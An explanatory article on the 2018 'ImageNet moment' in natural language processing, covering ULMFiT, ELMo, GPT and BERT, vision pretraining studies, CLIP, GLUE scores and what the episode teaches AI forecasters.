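# The "ImageNet moment" of 2018 in natural language processing, and what it teaches about forecasting AI

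## Background: word vectors, pretraining and the events of 2018

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as sorting documents by topic or answering questions about a passage. Until about 2018, researchers usually built a separate neural network for each task and trained most of it from scratch on examples labelled for that task alone. In 2018 several groups instead trained a network to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text, then adapted it to a particular task. The adapted networks beat systems designed specially for those tasks. Sebastian Ruder, who had worked on one of the new systems, named the change that July in his essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), published in the online magazine The Gradient.

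ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and by then computer vision researchers had been reusing networks trained on it for several years. Ruder's comparison was therefore partly a description and partly a forecast. Whether anyone could have predicted the gains of 2018 depends a good deal on which parts of the method were new that year, and so does what the episode can teach AI forecasters.

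### A film-review classifier, built twice

Suppose someone wants a program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and has 300 reviews that people have already labelled. A neural network for this job is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using adjustable values called parameters, and passes new lists to the next layer. The top layer gives a probability that the review is favourable. Training adjusts the parameters gradually to bring the output closer to the labels. If the parameters start at random values, 300 reviews are far too few, and the network mostly learns quirks of those particular reviews that don't hold for others.

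From 2013 the usual remedy was word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec compute these lists from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. "Dull" and "tedious" get similar lists, so what a network learns from reviews that call films dull can help it classify a review that calls a film tedious. The builder uses the vectors as the first layer of the network and trains the rest on the 300 reviews. Ruder's essay in The Gradient put the typical gain at two to three percentage points on tasks with little training data. Ruder's survey *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* traces the practice of sharing such lists between tasks to a 2008 system by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, which predates word2vec.

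Because the lists are fixed, a word has the same one in every sentence. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of "bank", which has a single vector whether the sentence is about money or a river. A more serious limit for the reviewer's program is that word vectors fill only the first layer. The layers above it, which must recognize "not nearly as bad as the trailer" as mild praise, still start from random values and are trained on only 300 reviews.

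The second way to build the classifier begins with a language model, a system trained to predict words in a text from the words around or before them. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, give the standard form. For a text of N words $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the model computes

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}),$$

which means that the probability of the whole text is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. Training raises this number on real text. Nobody has to label anything, since the word that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, so any book or encyclopedia will do as training material.

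Pretraining means training a network on a general task of this kind, where data are plentiful. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the builder replaces the top layer, which predicted words, with one that predicts "favourable" or "unfavourable", and continues training on the labelled reviews. Transfer means reusing what a network learned on one task to do better on another. Using pretrained word vectors is also a form of transfer, but only of the first layer. The pretraining shift is the change in 2018 from pretraining only the word vectors to pretraining the whole network.

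Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, measured how much labelling pretraining can save, using reviews from the film site IMDb. They pretrained a language model to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words, then continued the word prediction on film reviews before training the classifier. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When they also trained the model to predict words in 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. Their abstract gives only this hundredfold saving and doesn't mention the unlabelled reviews, although these are easy to obtain.

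### ImageNet and the competition of 2012

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in ImageNet in August 2014, in 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. Workers on a crowdsourcing site checked the labels. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories. Each team trained a program on the same set of more than a million photographs, then used it to label a separate test set. The competition was thus a benchmark, a fixed test set with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses.

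The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network, a many-layered network that passes small learned filters over the image. It had 60 million parameters and an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. A version trained on additional ImageNet pictures reached 15.3%, about 41% lower than the runner-up's error, which is apparently the source of the "41% better" in Ruder's essay in The Gradient. On the competition's own data the error was 37% lower than the runner-up's, a difference of roughly ten percentage points. The winning error had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before.

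Other teams followed quickly. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that year's winner cut the error to 11.7%. By 2017 the error had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the error of a trained human at about 5%.

Ruder's comparison depended not only on the competition result but also on the discovery that a network trained on ImageNet was useful for other tasks. Sharif Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) ran one of the more thorough early tests in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*. They took OverFeat, a publicly available network trained for the 2013 competition, and fed it pictures from quite different tasks, such as distinguishing 67 kinds of indoor scene or 102 kinds of flower. For each picture, they took the 4,096 numbers produced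 by one of the upper layers and gave them to a simple linear classifier. These internal representations are the ImageNet features. The classifier named 69.0% of the indoor scenes correctly, against 64.0% for the best earlier method that used no such network, and 86.8% of the flowers, against 80.7%.

The researchers got those figures after enlarging the training sets with cropped and rotated copies of the pictures. Without the copies, the same approach scored 58.4% and 74.7%, below the best rivals on both tasks. Still, the rivals had elaborate designs specific to each task, while the features came from a network that had never been trained for either.

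That experiment used the ImageNet network without training it further. Vision researchers also fine-tuned such networks, and often got better results. Sharif Razavian and colleagues cite work by Ross Girshick and others in which fine-tuning raised average precision at finding objects in photographs from 46.2 to 53.1 out of 100. By 2018, according to Howard and Ruder, people who built applied vision systems rarely trained them from scratch.

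### The same idea for text, in 2015

Pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning it was not an invention of 2018. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, had proposed it at Google in November 2015. They worked with LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward, and among their tests was the IMDb task of judging film reviews, with 25,000 labelled reviews and another 50,000 without labels for training. An LSTM that started from random values got 13.50% of the test reviews wrong. Starting from word vectors brought the error down to 10.00%, and starting from a pretrained language model brought it to 7.64%. (That last figure is from their table of results. Their running text has 8.98%, which would still be an improvement on word vectors.)

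Dai and Le preferred a slightly different form of pretraining, in which the network reads a review and then has to reproduce it word for word. Its error rate was 7.24%, slightly better than the previous best of 7.42%. The network correctly classified some reviews that a method based on single words and word pairs got wrong, including one that defended a horror film as "not at all as bad as some people on here are saying".

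The results were less consistent on other datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes, where each review is a single sentence, the pretrained language model did slightly worse than a random start (21.7% error against 20.3%). Pretraining helped there only when Dai and Le added text from outside the dataset. With 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon, the reproduce-the-text method reduced the error to 16.7%. This was an early hint that the amount of text mattered. But they had not shown that one pretrained network could serve many kinds of task, because they pretrained a new network for each dataset, on its own text or on closely related reviews.

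A few researchers adopted the method. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), by Takeru Miyato, Dai and Ian Goodfellow, used language-model pretraining and found it very effective on every dataset tested. But *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), which applied pretraining to systems that generate text, still described Dai and Le's work as "amongst the rare studies" to show a benefit. Howard and Ruder later blamed the slow uptake on a lack of knowledge about how to fine-tune.

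### The events of 2018

The dates below are those on which the papers or announcements first appeared.

- January: Jeremy Howard, of fast.ai and the University of San Francisco, and Ruder, then at the National University of Ireland in Galway and the company Aylien, released ULMFiT, the system in the film-review experiment above. They pretrained an LSTM language model on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned the whole network to classify texts.
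- February: Peters and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, presented ELMo. They pretrained a pair of linked LSTM language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, on about 30 million sentences, and added the internal outputs to existing systems for six tasks.
- April: Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, introduced a benchmark that combines several existing language tasks into one overall score. They deliberately included tasks with little training data, so as to favour systems that carry knowledge from one task to another.
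- 11 June: OpenAI announced the system that became known as GPT, on the date shown in a copy of the announcement at Longterm Wiki. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, describe a language model pretrained on over 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned. It is a transformer, a type of network that relates the words of a passage to one another directly, where an LSTM has to carry them along in memory.
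- 8 July: Ruder's essay appeared, according to the listing on The Gradient's *Perspectives* page. It argued from three systems, ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT, since BERT did not exist yet.
- August: Rowan Zellers and colleagues published *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with wrong answers screened to be hard for the language systems of the day. In an example that *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) reprints, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right continuation has her nervously setting her fingers on the keys.
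- October: Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, presented Google's system, a transformer pretrained on books and the English Wikipedia, some 3.3 billion words in all. During pretraining they hid a portion of the words and had the network fill them in from the text on both sides.

The date given for ELMo is a little misleading. Peters and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model held the top score on a well-known question-answering benchmark as of 17 November 2017, so anyone who watched that leaderboard had some warning before 2018 began.

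ELMo also differs from the other three systems in how it transfers what it learned. Peters and colleagues kept the pretrained network's parameters fixed and supplied its outputs to a separate system for each task, much as Sharif Razavian and colleagues had done with ImageNet features. These outputs dealt with the "bank" problem, because each word's numbers now depended on the sentence around it, but someone still had to design and train the system for each task. ULMFiT, GPT and BERT used fine-tuning instead and needed very few task-specific parts. BERT needed only one additional output layer. Devlin and colleagues released their pretrained network and say that anyone starting from it could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or in a few hours on an ordinary graphics chip.

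The four systems were not independent discoveries. Kenton Lee is an author of both the ELMo and BERT papers, and Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet network, is an author of the GPT paper. In it, Radford and colleagues name Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as the closest to their own. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller of their two main BERT models the same size as GPT so that they could compare the two directly, and they presented reading in both directions as the remedy for a weakness in GPT's design. By the time BERT appeared, most of its ingredients had been public for at least four months.

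## The comparison with ImageNet: the argument and how it fared

The phrase "ImageNet moment" can refer to either of two events in computer vision. One is the upset in the 2012 ImageNet competition, after which most rival teams switched to deep networks within a year. The other is the slower discovery, from about 2013, that features learned from ImageNet were useful for quite different tasks.

In his essay in The Gradient, Ruder treats both events as similarly important, but his claim about language concerns the second. He likens pretrained language models to pretrained ImageNet networks, which people download and adapt to their own tasks. The first event, the competition upset, is a rather poor match for 2018. In 2012 neural networks displaced a different kind of method, whereas by 2018 most NLP researchers were already training neural networks. The 2018 gains also came on many separate benchmarks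 over several months, rather than in one startling result at a single contest.

An "ImageNet moment" can mean a competition upset like the one in 2012 or the spread of reusable features, and not everyone kept the two apart. Fast Forward Labs' *Breakthroughs in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2018), a newsletter item from that August, used the phrase in the second sense and credited transfer learning with making deep learning easier to adopt in computer vision. ArtsJournal's *Have researchers taught AI how to recognize and understand language* (2018), a repost of a Wired article, treated the reuse of ImageNet models as part of the 2012 breakthrough. The difference matters to forecasters because a competition upset has a date and a score, so people can bet on one in advance, while the value of reusable features emerges gradually and in many places. Reusable features are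 easier to study by experiment, though, because a researcher can change the pretraining data, or omit pretraining, and measure the effect.

### The argument of July 2018

In a vision network trained on ImageNet, the lowest layers respond to edges, the layers above them to patterns and parts, and the highest to whole objects. Ruder argued that using word vectors is like giving a vision network only its edge detectors. Word vectors help with many tasks, but the language network still has to learn the rest from the labelled examples, including what a "not" negates and whom a "she" refers to.

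If that was right, NLP needed its own equivalent of ImageNet, and Ruder tried to work out what that dataset should be like. Earlier research had found that ImageNet features stayed useful when the training set had fewer photographs or fewer categories. Careful labelling might not be essential either, since researchers at Facebook had just got good results using hashtags as labels. "Without any more concrete insights", as he put it, he decided that the dataset should be large, on the order of millions of examples, and representative of the field's problems. He considered five tasks.

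| Task | What the network has to do | Data Ruder mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Mark the words in a passage that answer a question | Over 100,000 question-answer pairs (SQuAD) |
| Natural language inference | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither | 570,000 sentence pairs (SNLI) |
| Machine translation | Turn a sentence into another language | 40 million English-French sentence pairs |
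| Constituency parsing | Output the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree | Millions of roughly labelled parses |
| Language modelling | Predict the next word | Benchmarks of up to a billion words, plus any other text |

The first two datasets have fewer than a million examples, while the ImageNet competition had about 1.28 million training photographs. Ruder kept both tasks as candidates because people could collect more data for them. The size requirement therefore ruled nothing out, and the choice depended on which task was most representative.

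He objected to some of the candidates because datasets that people write to order can contain spurious cues, patterns of wording that give away the answer, and a network may learn those instead of the language. He supported language modelling with the example of an unfinished sentence, "The service was poor, but the food was". To predict "delicious", a system must have learned which words describe food and that "but" signals a contrast with "poor". Good prediction therefore seems to require grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world.

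That is a reasonable account of what a very good predictor would need, but it doesn't show that an actual network acquires this knowledge, or that a network trained to translate would acquire less of it. Ruder cited studies in which language models captured long-distance dependencies, nested sentence structure and sentiment. He also cited a finding that language models beat two other kinds of label-free training on syntactic tasks while using less data, but he gave no comparison with translation or inference. He described this part of his argument as "purely conceptual" and said that the proof had come from ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT.

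His other reason was practical. He thought training without labels would help languages that NLP had neglected. More than 4,500 languages have over 1,000 speakers each, but very few of them have large labelled datasets.

### The theory behind the analogy

Ruder admitted that nobody understood very well why ImageNet features transfer. He sketched one possible explanation, from work Baxter published in 2000 on "bias learning", where "bias" means the restriction on which solutions a learning program will consider.

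The film-review classifier shows why a restriction helps. If the program could choose any function from texts to verdicts, countless functions would fit the 300 labelled reviews perfectly but disagree about the next one. In a smaller set of candidate functions, called a hypothesis space and written $\mathcal{H}$, fewer functions fit the reviews by chance, so the program needs fewer examples. But a small space may not contain a good function at all.

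Baxter's model has a family of possible spaces, $\mathbb{H}$, and an environment, which consists of all the tasks in a field. The aim is to find the $\mathcal{H} \in \mathbb{H}$ that performs best across the environment. The learner sees only a sample of the tasks, but a space that works for enough of them is likely to work for new tasks from the same environment. In the film-review example, pretraining is roughly like choosing the space, and fine-tuning on the 300 reviews is roughly like choosing one function within it.

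Ruder then described both kinds of pretraining in these terms. A network trained on ImageNet learns 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, one for each category, and a language model learns one classification task for each word in its vocabulary. On this account, both should transfer if the training tasks are numerous enough and come from the same environment as the tasks people care about.

The second condition is hard to check in advance. For instance, the sketch doesn't specify whether naming the main object in a photograph and tracing its outline belong to the same environment. The theory makes transfer plausible but doesn't predict how much there will be, so Ruder had to rely on experiments for that.

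### What ImageNet features depend on

His remark about fewer photographs and categories was based on *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, a 2016 study by Huh, Agrawal and Efros. They pretrained the network design that won in 2012 on various reduced versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned each copy for three other tasks. They examined object detection most closely. In this task, a system must name the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. Detection is usually scored by average precision, from 0 to 100, which falls when the system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

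The pretrained network scored 58.3 with about 1,000 photographs per category, 57.0 with 500, and 54.6 with 250. (The paper's summary puts the loss from halving the data at 1.5 points, but these figures give 1.3.) A network that started from random values scored 41.3, according to an earlier paper. Pretraining on a quarter of the photographs therefore gave 13.3 of the 17 points gained by pretraining on all of them.

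Huh and colleagues also merged the 1,000 categories into 127 broad ones, so that the network no longer had to tell similar breeds or species apart. Its detection score fell by 2.8 points, and its accuracy at classifying 397 kinds of scene fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. A network without pretraining scored 35.7% on the scene task. When they removed every category that appeared in the detection test, pretraining on the remaining 771 worked nearly as well as pretraining on the full set.

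These results cast some doubt on the requirement that a pretraining dataset be large. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose steadily with more photographs, but the benefit to other tasks grew much more slowly. A forecaster who used vision as a guide to language might have expected returns from extra pretraining text to diminish quickly. But all of these experiments used one fairly small network, which may have lacked the capacity to learn more from extra photographs.

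In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook tested that possibility. They trained much larger networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, then adapted them to other tasks. The network that did best on ImageNet was pretrained on 940 million pictures, with about 1,500 hashtags chosen to match the ImageNet categories. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, its first guess was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 79.8% for training on ImageNet alone.

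On classification tasks, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pictures $n$,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log n,$$

so that each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. The slope $b$ was greater for larger networks, which suggests that the size of the network had indeed been holding back the gains. The curve began to flatten between one billion and 3.5 billion pictures. Wrong labels did surprisingly little damage. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the hashtags at random, accuracy dropped by less than one point.

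Object detection improved only slightly, even though the hashtag dataset was vastly bigger than ImageNet. The best hashtag-trained network scored 45.2 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which people have marked the objects, while its ImageNet-trained counterpart scored 43.7. For the smallest network, the extra data sometimes made the results worse. Hashtag pretraining also lowered the score for locating points on the human body, such as joints, from 67.0 to 65.3. Mahajan and colleagues suspected that it made networks better at naming objects but worse at locating them precisely, which seems plausible because a hashtag doesn't show where in the picture something is.

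Their results on the choice of hashtags support the same conclusion. On the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories, the matching hashtags did better than a general set with twice as many pictures. On a test with 9,000 categories, the general set was ahead by about seven points. These results support Ruder's requirement of representativeness more than his requirement of size. He cited the study for its success on ImageNet but left out its weak results on detection.

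A third study, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), gives some support to both sides. It tested 16 networks on 12 other classification datasets. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy elsewhere was 0.96 with fine-tuning, and 0.99 when the researchers kept the networks fixed and used only their outputs. Progress on ImageNet had therefore carried over very well to other image datasets. But all 12 tests were classification tasks, the kind most like ImageNet, and even then two of them, small datasets whose categories closely resemble one another, gained almost nothing from pretraining. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that ImageNet features were "less general than previously suggested".

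Both this study and the one on hashtags appeared in May 2018, two months before the essay. By then there was good evidence that the success of ImageNet features depended on how closely the new task resembled the old one.

### Detectors without pretraining

Ruder had also repeated a remark by Mahajan and colleagues that people would now consider it "foolhardy" to do without ImageNet pretraining. Two of those colleagues, Kaiming He and Ross Girshick, tried doing without it within six months of making the remark. They and Piotr Dollár, also at Facebook, published the results in November 2018, a month after BERT.

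He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained the same object detector twice on 118,000 COCO pictures, once starting from ImageNet features and once from random values. They left its design and settings almost unchanged, but they trained for longer and replaced the usual method of normalization. Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, and the usual method works badly when a computer can process only a few large pictures at a time.

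After the usual 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector was well ahead of the one started from random weights, with an average precision of 40.3 against 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the random-start detector had caught up, scoring 41.3 against 41.1. Results were similar for a larger network, and a very large one did slightly better without pretraining (50.9 against 50.3). Earlier comparisons had apparently stopped training the random-start detectors too soon.

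The detector trained from scratch needed three times as many steps, but the pretrained one had already been through 1.28 million ImageNet photographs a hundred times. People tended to leave out that earlier training because somebody else had done it. When it is included, each detector processed about nine trillion pixels, based on the picture sizes that He and colleagues give. The comparison was fair in that sense, although a user who downloads a pretrained network still saves the time spent on pretraining.

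They then repeated the experiment with fewer labelled pictures. The scores are again average precision, for the smaller of their two standard networks.

| Labelled COCO pictures | Start from ImageNet features | Start from random values |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 or more training pictures, pretraining made no difference to the final score. Somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500, it began to matter a great deal. With 1,000 pictures, a separate search for better settings raised the score of the detector trained from a random start to 5.4, still far behind the pretrained one. The number of pictures needed also depends on how much each one contains. On the older PASCAL VOC dataset, with 15,000 training pictures, the pretrained detector won by 82.7 to 77.6. Those pictures contain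 about two marked objects each, compared with seven in COCO, so there is less to learn from.

The study does limited damage to Ruder's argument. His main promise concerned tasks with few labelled examples, and the bottom two rows of the table support it. Howard and Ruder's film-review experiment had measured the same kind of benefit, a reduction in the number of labels needed. But the study does undermine the belief that vision had come to depend on ImageNet pretraining in general, which the essay had presented as settled.

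This evidence also makes vision a less obvious guide to the future of language, because it suggests that pretraining was a substitute for labelled data and would lose its value wherever people collected enough labels. Kaiming He and colleagues called it a "historical workaround" that would probably last for some time, and suggested that researchers put more effort into collecting data for the target task. Someone who expected NLP to follow the same path would have predicted that pretrained language models would be most useful for projects with small datasets and would fade as datasets grew.

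### Free answers

The main reason NLP didn't follow that path seems to be that word prediction, unlike ImageNet pretraining, doesn't need people to label the data. Ruder had noticed this difference.

Even the small language systems of 2018 had far more right answers to train on than the ImageNet competition supplied. ImageNet had one label for each of 1.28 million photographs. ULMFiT trained on Wikipedia articles containing about 103 million words, each of which could serve as a right answer, or some 80 times as many. Many of those words are trivial to predict, and a network may well learn less from an average word than from an average photograph. But the ImageNet competition kept essentially the same training photographs for years, while a language team that wanted more data could simply collect more text. Nine months after ULMFiT, BERT used over 30 times as many words.

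Ruder listed free data among the biggest benefits of language modelling and didn't treat it as a flaw in his comparison with ImageNet. It didn't weaken his argument that pretrained language models would become a standard tool, as ImageNet networks had. But the comparison was misleading about how far the method could go, because it suggested one good dataset that everyone would reuse, whereas language pretraining could keep growing with the supply of text and computing power.

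Free labels can't be the whole explanation, because vision had those too. Huh and colleagues described several methods that train a network to predict one part of its input from another, such as the colours of a picture or the sound that goes with it. The resulting features often worked nearly as well as those from ImageNet, but by 2016 none had worked better. Pretraining on 100 million Flickr photographs with users' own tags hadn't brought any substantial improvement either. The Instagram experiment of 2018 did, but mainly on classification. Word prediction also required much of what NLP tasks require, as Ruder had tried to show with his restaurant sentence. Vision researchers had no equally good task for unlabelled pictures at the time.

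### CLIP and the comparison in reverse

By 2021 vision researchers were looking to NLP for an approach to copy. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) observed that raw web text had proved more useful in NLP than high-quality labelled datasets, while it was still standard in vision to pretrain on datasets such as ImageNet. They asked whether learning from web text could bring a similar breakthrough in vision. They developed their system, CLIP, at OpenAI, and two of them, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, had also co-written the GPT paper.

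For training data, they collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

The researchers first copied language pretraining quite literally, training a network to produce each caption word by word. It learned to recognize ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. People describe the same picture in so many ways that predicting the exact wording is very hard. The researchers therefore trained the system to match a batch of pictures with a batch of texts, which made learning a further four times as efficient.

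Matching works as follows. One network turns each picture $i$ into a list of numbers $u_i$, and another turns each text $j$ into a list $v_j$ of the same length. Both are scaled so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how similar they are. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the probability that the system assigns to text $j$ as the partner of picture $i$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j / T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_k / T)},$$

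where $T$ is a number, also learned during training, that controls how sharply the system favours the best match. Training raises the probability of the true partner, $p(i \mid i)$, and does the same in the other direction, from texts to pictures. The batches were very large, with $N$ = 32,768, so each picture had to be told apart from tens of thousands of wrong captions.

After this training, CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples. The user writes a short description for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description that best matches the picture. A category's name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one category for the crane that is a bird and another for the crane on a building site. Writing better descriptions and averaging over 80 of them raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five points.

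Given the names of the categories but no labelled examples, CLIP classified 76.2% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, about the same as ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. An earlier system that also worked from category names had reached 11.5%, although it had started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers also compared CLIP with a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50's features, the kind of reuse that had made ImageNet valuable. CLIP, again without labelled examples, did better on 16 of 27 datasets.

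CLIP lost on the other 11, in some cases badly. It trailed by more than ten points at telling apart species of flower and variants of aircraft, and it was weak at counting objects and classifying satellite images. It got 88% of handwritten digits right, worse than a basic statistical method applied directly to the pixels, evidently because its training data contained almost no such pictures. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP "does little to address" the tendency of deep networks to fail on unfamiliar data. It only reduces how much of the data is unfamiliar. They also checked their progress against thousands of labelled test examples while developing the system, so the claim that it needed no labels is slightly overstated.

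CLIP did better as a source of reusable features. A simple classifier trained on its features beat one trained on the features of the best ImageNet network on 21 of the 27 datasets. One of the larger gains, 14.7 points, was on German traffic signs. ImageNet has only one category for all traffic and street signs, and the researchers suggested that this may have trained networks to ignore the differences between them. If they are right, this is a clear example of the problem behind Ruder's second requirement, which is that a dataset can leave out distinctions that later tasks need.

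The language approach carried over to vision, with changes. Ordinary text supplied a much wider range of answers than ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and researchers didn't have to hire annotators. But the pictures still needed text that people had written about them. The researchers also estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computation to match the best specialised systems without using labelled examples itself, which was out of reach on the hardware of the time.

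Vision researchers moved away from ImageNet slowly. *Do we still need ImageNet pre-training in remote sensing scene classification?* (2021) reports that pretraining on ImageNet's pictures without the labels worked as well as pretraining with them, or better, at least for overhead images. A second round of pretraining on overhead images improved results further. Two months later, *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) renewed the case for pretraining with hashtags, because they carry some meaning and are still easy to collect in bulk. Even then, more than three years after Ruder's essay, it described classification on labelled collections such as ImageNet as arguably the most popular way to pretrain a vision network.

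## Benchmark scores before and after the pretraining shift

When the winning error on ImageNet dropped in 2012, the organisers had results from two earlier years to compare it with. NLP had many benchmarks in 2018 but no yearly contest with the same standing. The closest equivalent, GLUE, appeared that April, after the pretraining shift had begun. Researchers soon treated its overall score as a measure of progress in the whole field. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes and criticises this practice.

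### Nine tasks and one average

GLUE has nine English-language tasks. In each, a system reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and gives a label or a rating. Teams upload their systems' answers to a website, which scores them. The table lists the tasks with BERT's results and the human baseline, which is the score a sample of people reached under stated conditions. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured that baseline in *Human vs. Muppet*, after BERT had appeared.

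| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | BERT | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review favourable? | 67,000 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
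| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 87.1 | 92.7 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or do neither? | 393,000 | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 108,000 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | What does a pronoun refer to? | 634 | 65.1 | 95.9 |

Some tasks have two measures (STS-B, for instance, uses two kinds of correlation), and GLUE averages those first. The overall score is then the plain average of the nine task scores $s_t$,

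$$\text{GLUE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9} s_t .$$

BERT's nine scores add up to about 725, which gives 80.5.

The overall score weights its nine tasks equally, even though the Quora test set has 391,000 question pairs and the WNLI test set has 146. One more right answer on WNLI raises the overall score by almost 0.08 points. The tasks also use different scales. Uninformed guessing gets zero on CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100, but about 50 on the film-review task.

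### From April 2018 to July 2019

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best of the designers' own test systems | about 69 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| 25 February 2019 | MT-DNN, Microsoft's system based on BERT | 82.7 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN, later version | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, later version | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | Best system on the leaderboard | 88.4 |

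Sources differ slightly on the first figure. OpenAI's announcement of GPT gives 68.9 as the previous best, while the revised GLUE paper gives 70.0. The February score comes from Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, and the May score from Nangia and Bowman. The June score comes from Microsoft's announcement that its system had passed the human baseline of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report the July score in *SuperGLUE*.

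In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues concluded from their own tests that "solving GLUE is beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, an October 2019 article in Quanta Magazine, dates this judgement to April 2018 and calls it short-lived, because BERT appeared six months later. If solving GLUE means matching the human average, the judgement held for about 14 months. Read literally, it was about the methods of early 2018, so no later system could refute it. The revised paper, which cites work from 2019, still included it. The judgement is hard to score as a forecast because it gives neither a date nor a threshold.

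GLUE also started too late to record what came before the shift. ELMo and ULMFiT were already public, and the best of the designers' own systems used ELMo. The SuperGLUE paper gives a score of 63.7 for the strongest system that used neither multi-task training nor any pretraining beyond word vectors. That score, from one system run in 2018, is an estimate of how well the older methods performed, but it doesn't show how fast they had been improving. A forecaster drawing a trend line in April 2018 would have had GLUE scores from only one date.

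### How people scored 87.1

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers through an online platform. For each task, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 labelled examples, and they had to get at least 65% of them right to continue. Those who passed answered a random sample of 500 test items per task, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted as the human one, except on the similarity task, where Nangia and Bowman averaged the five ratings. The designers added the result to the leaderboard in February 2019, according to Quanta Magazine, so it lasted about four months as a target.

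Nangia and Bowman described 87.1 as a conservative estimate of human performance, and it was clearly conservative on several tasks. Their crowdworkers had seen 20 examples, while BERT had trained on as many as 393,000. On the Quora task, Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the official answers, and the workers did much worse than BERT. On the grammar task, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3, about five points higher than the crowdworkers.

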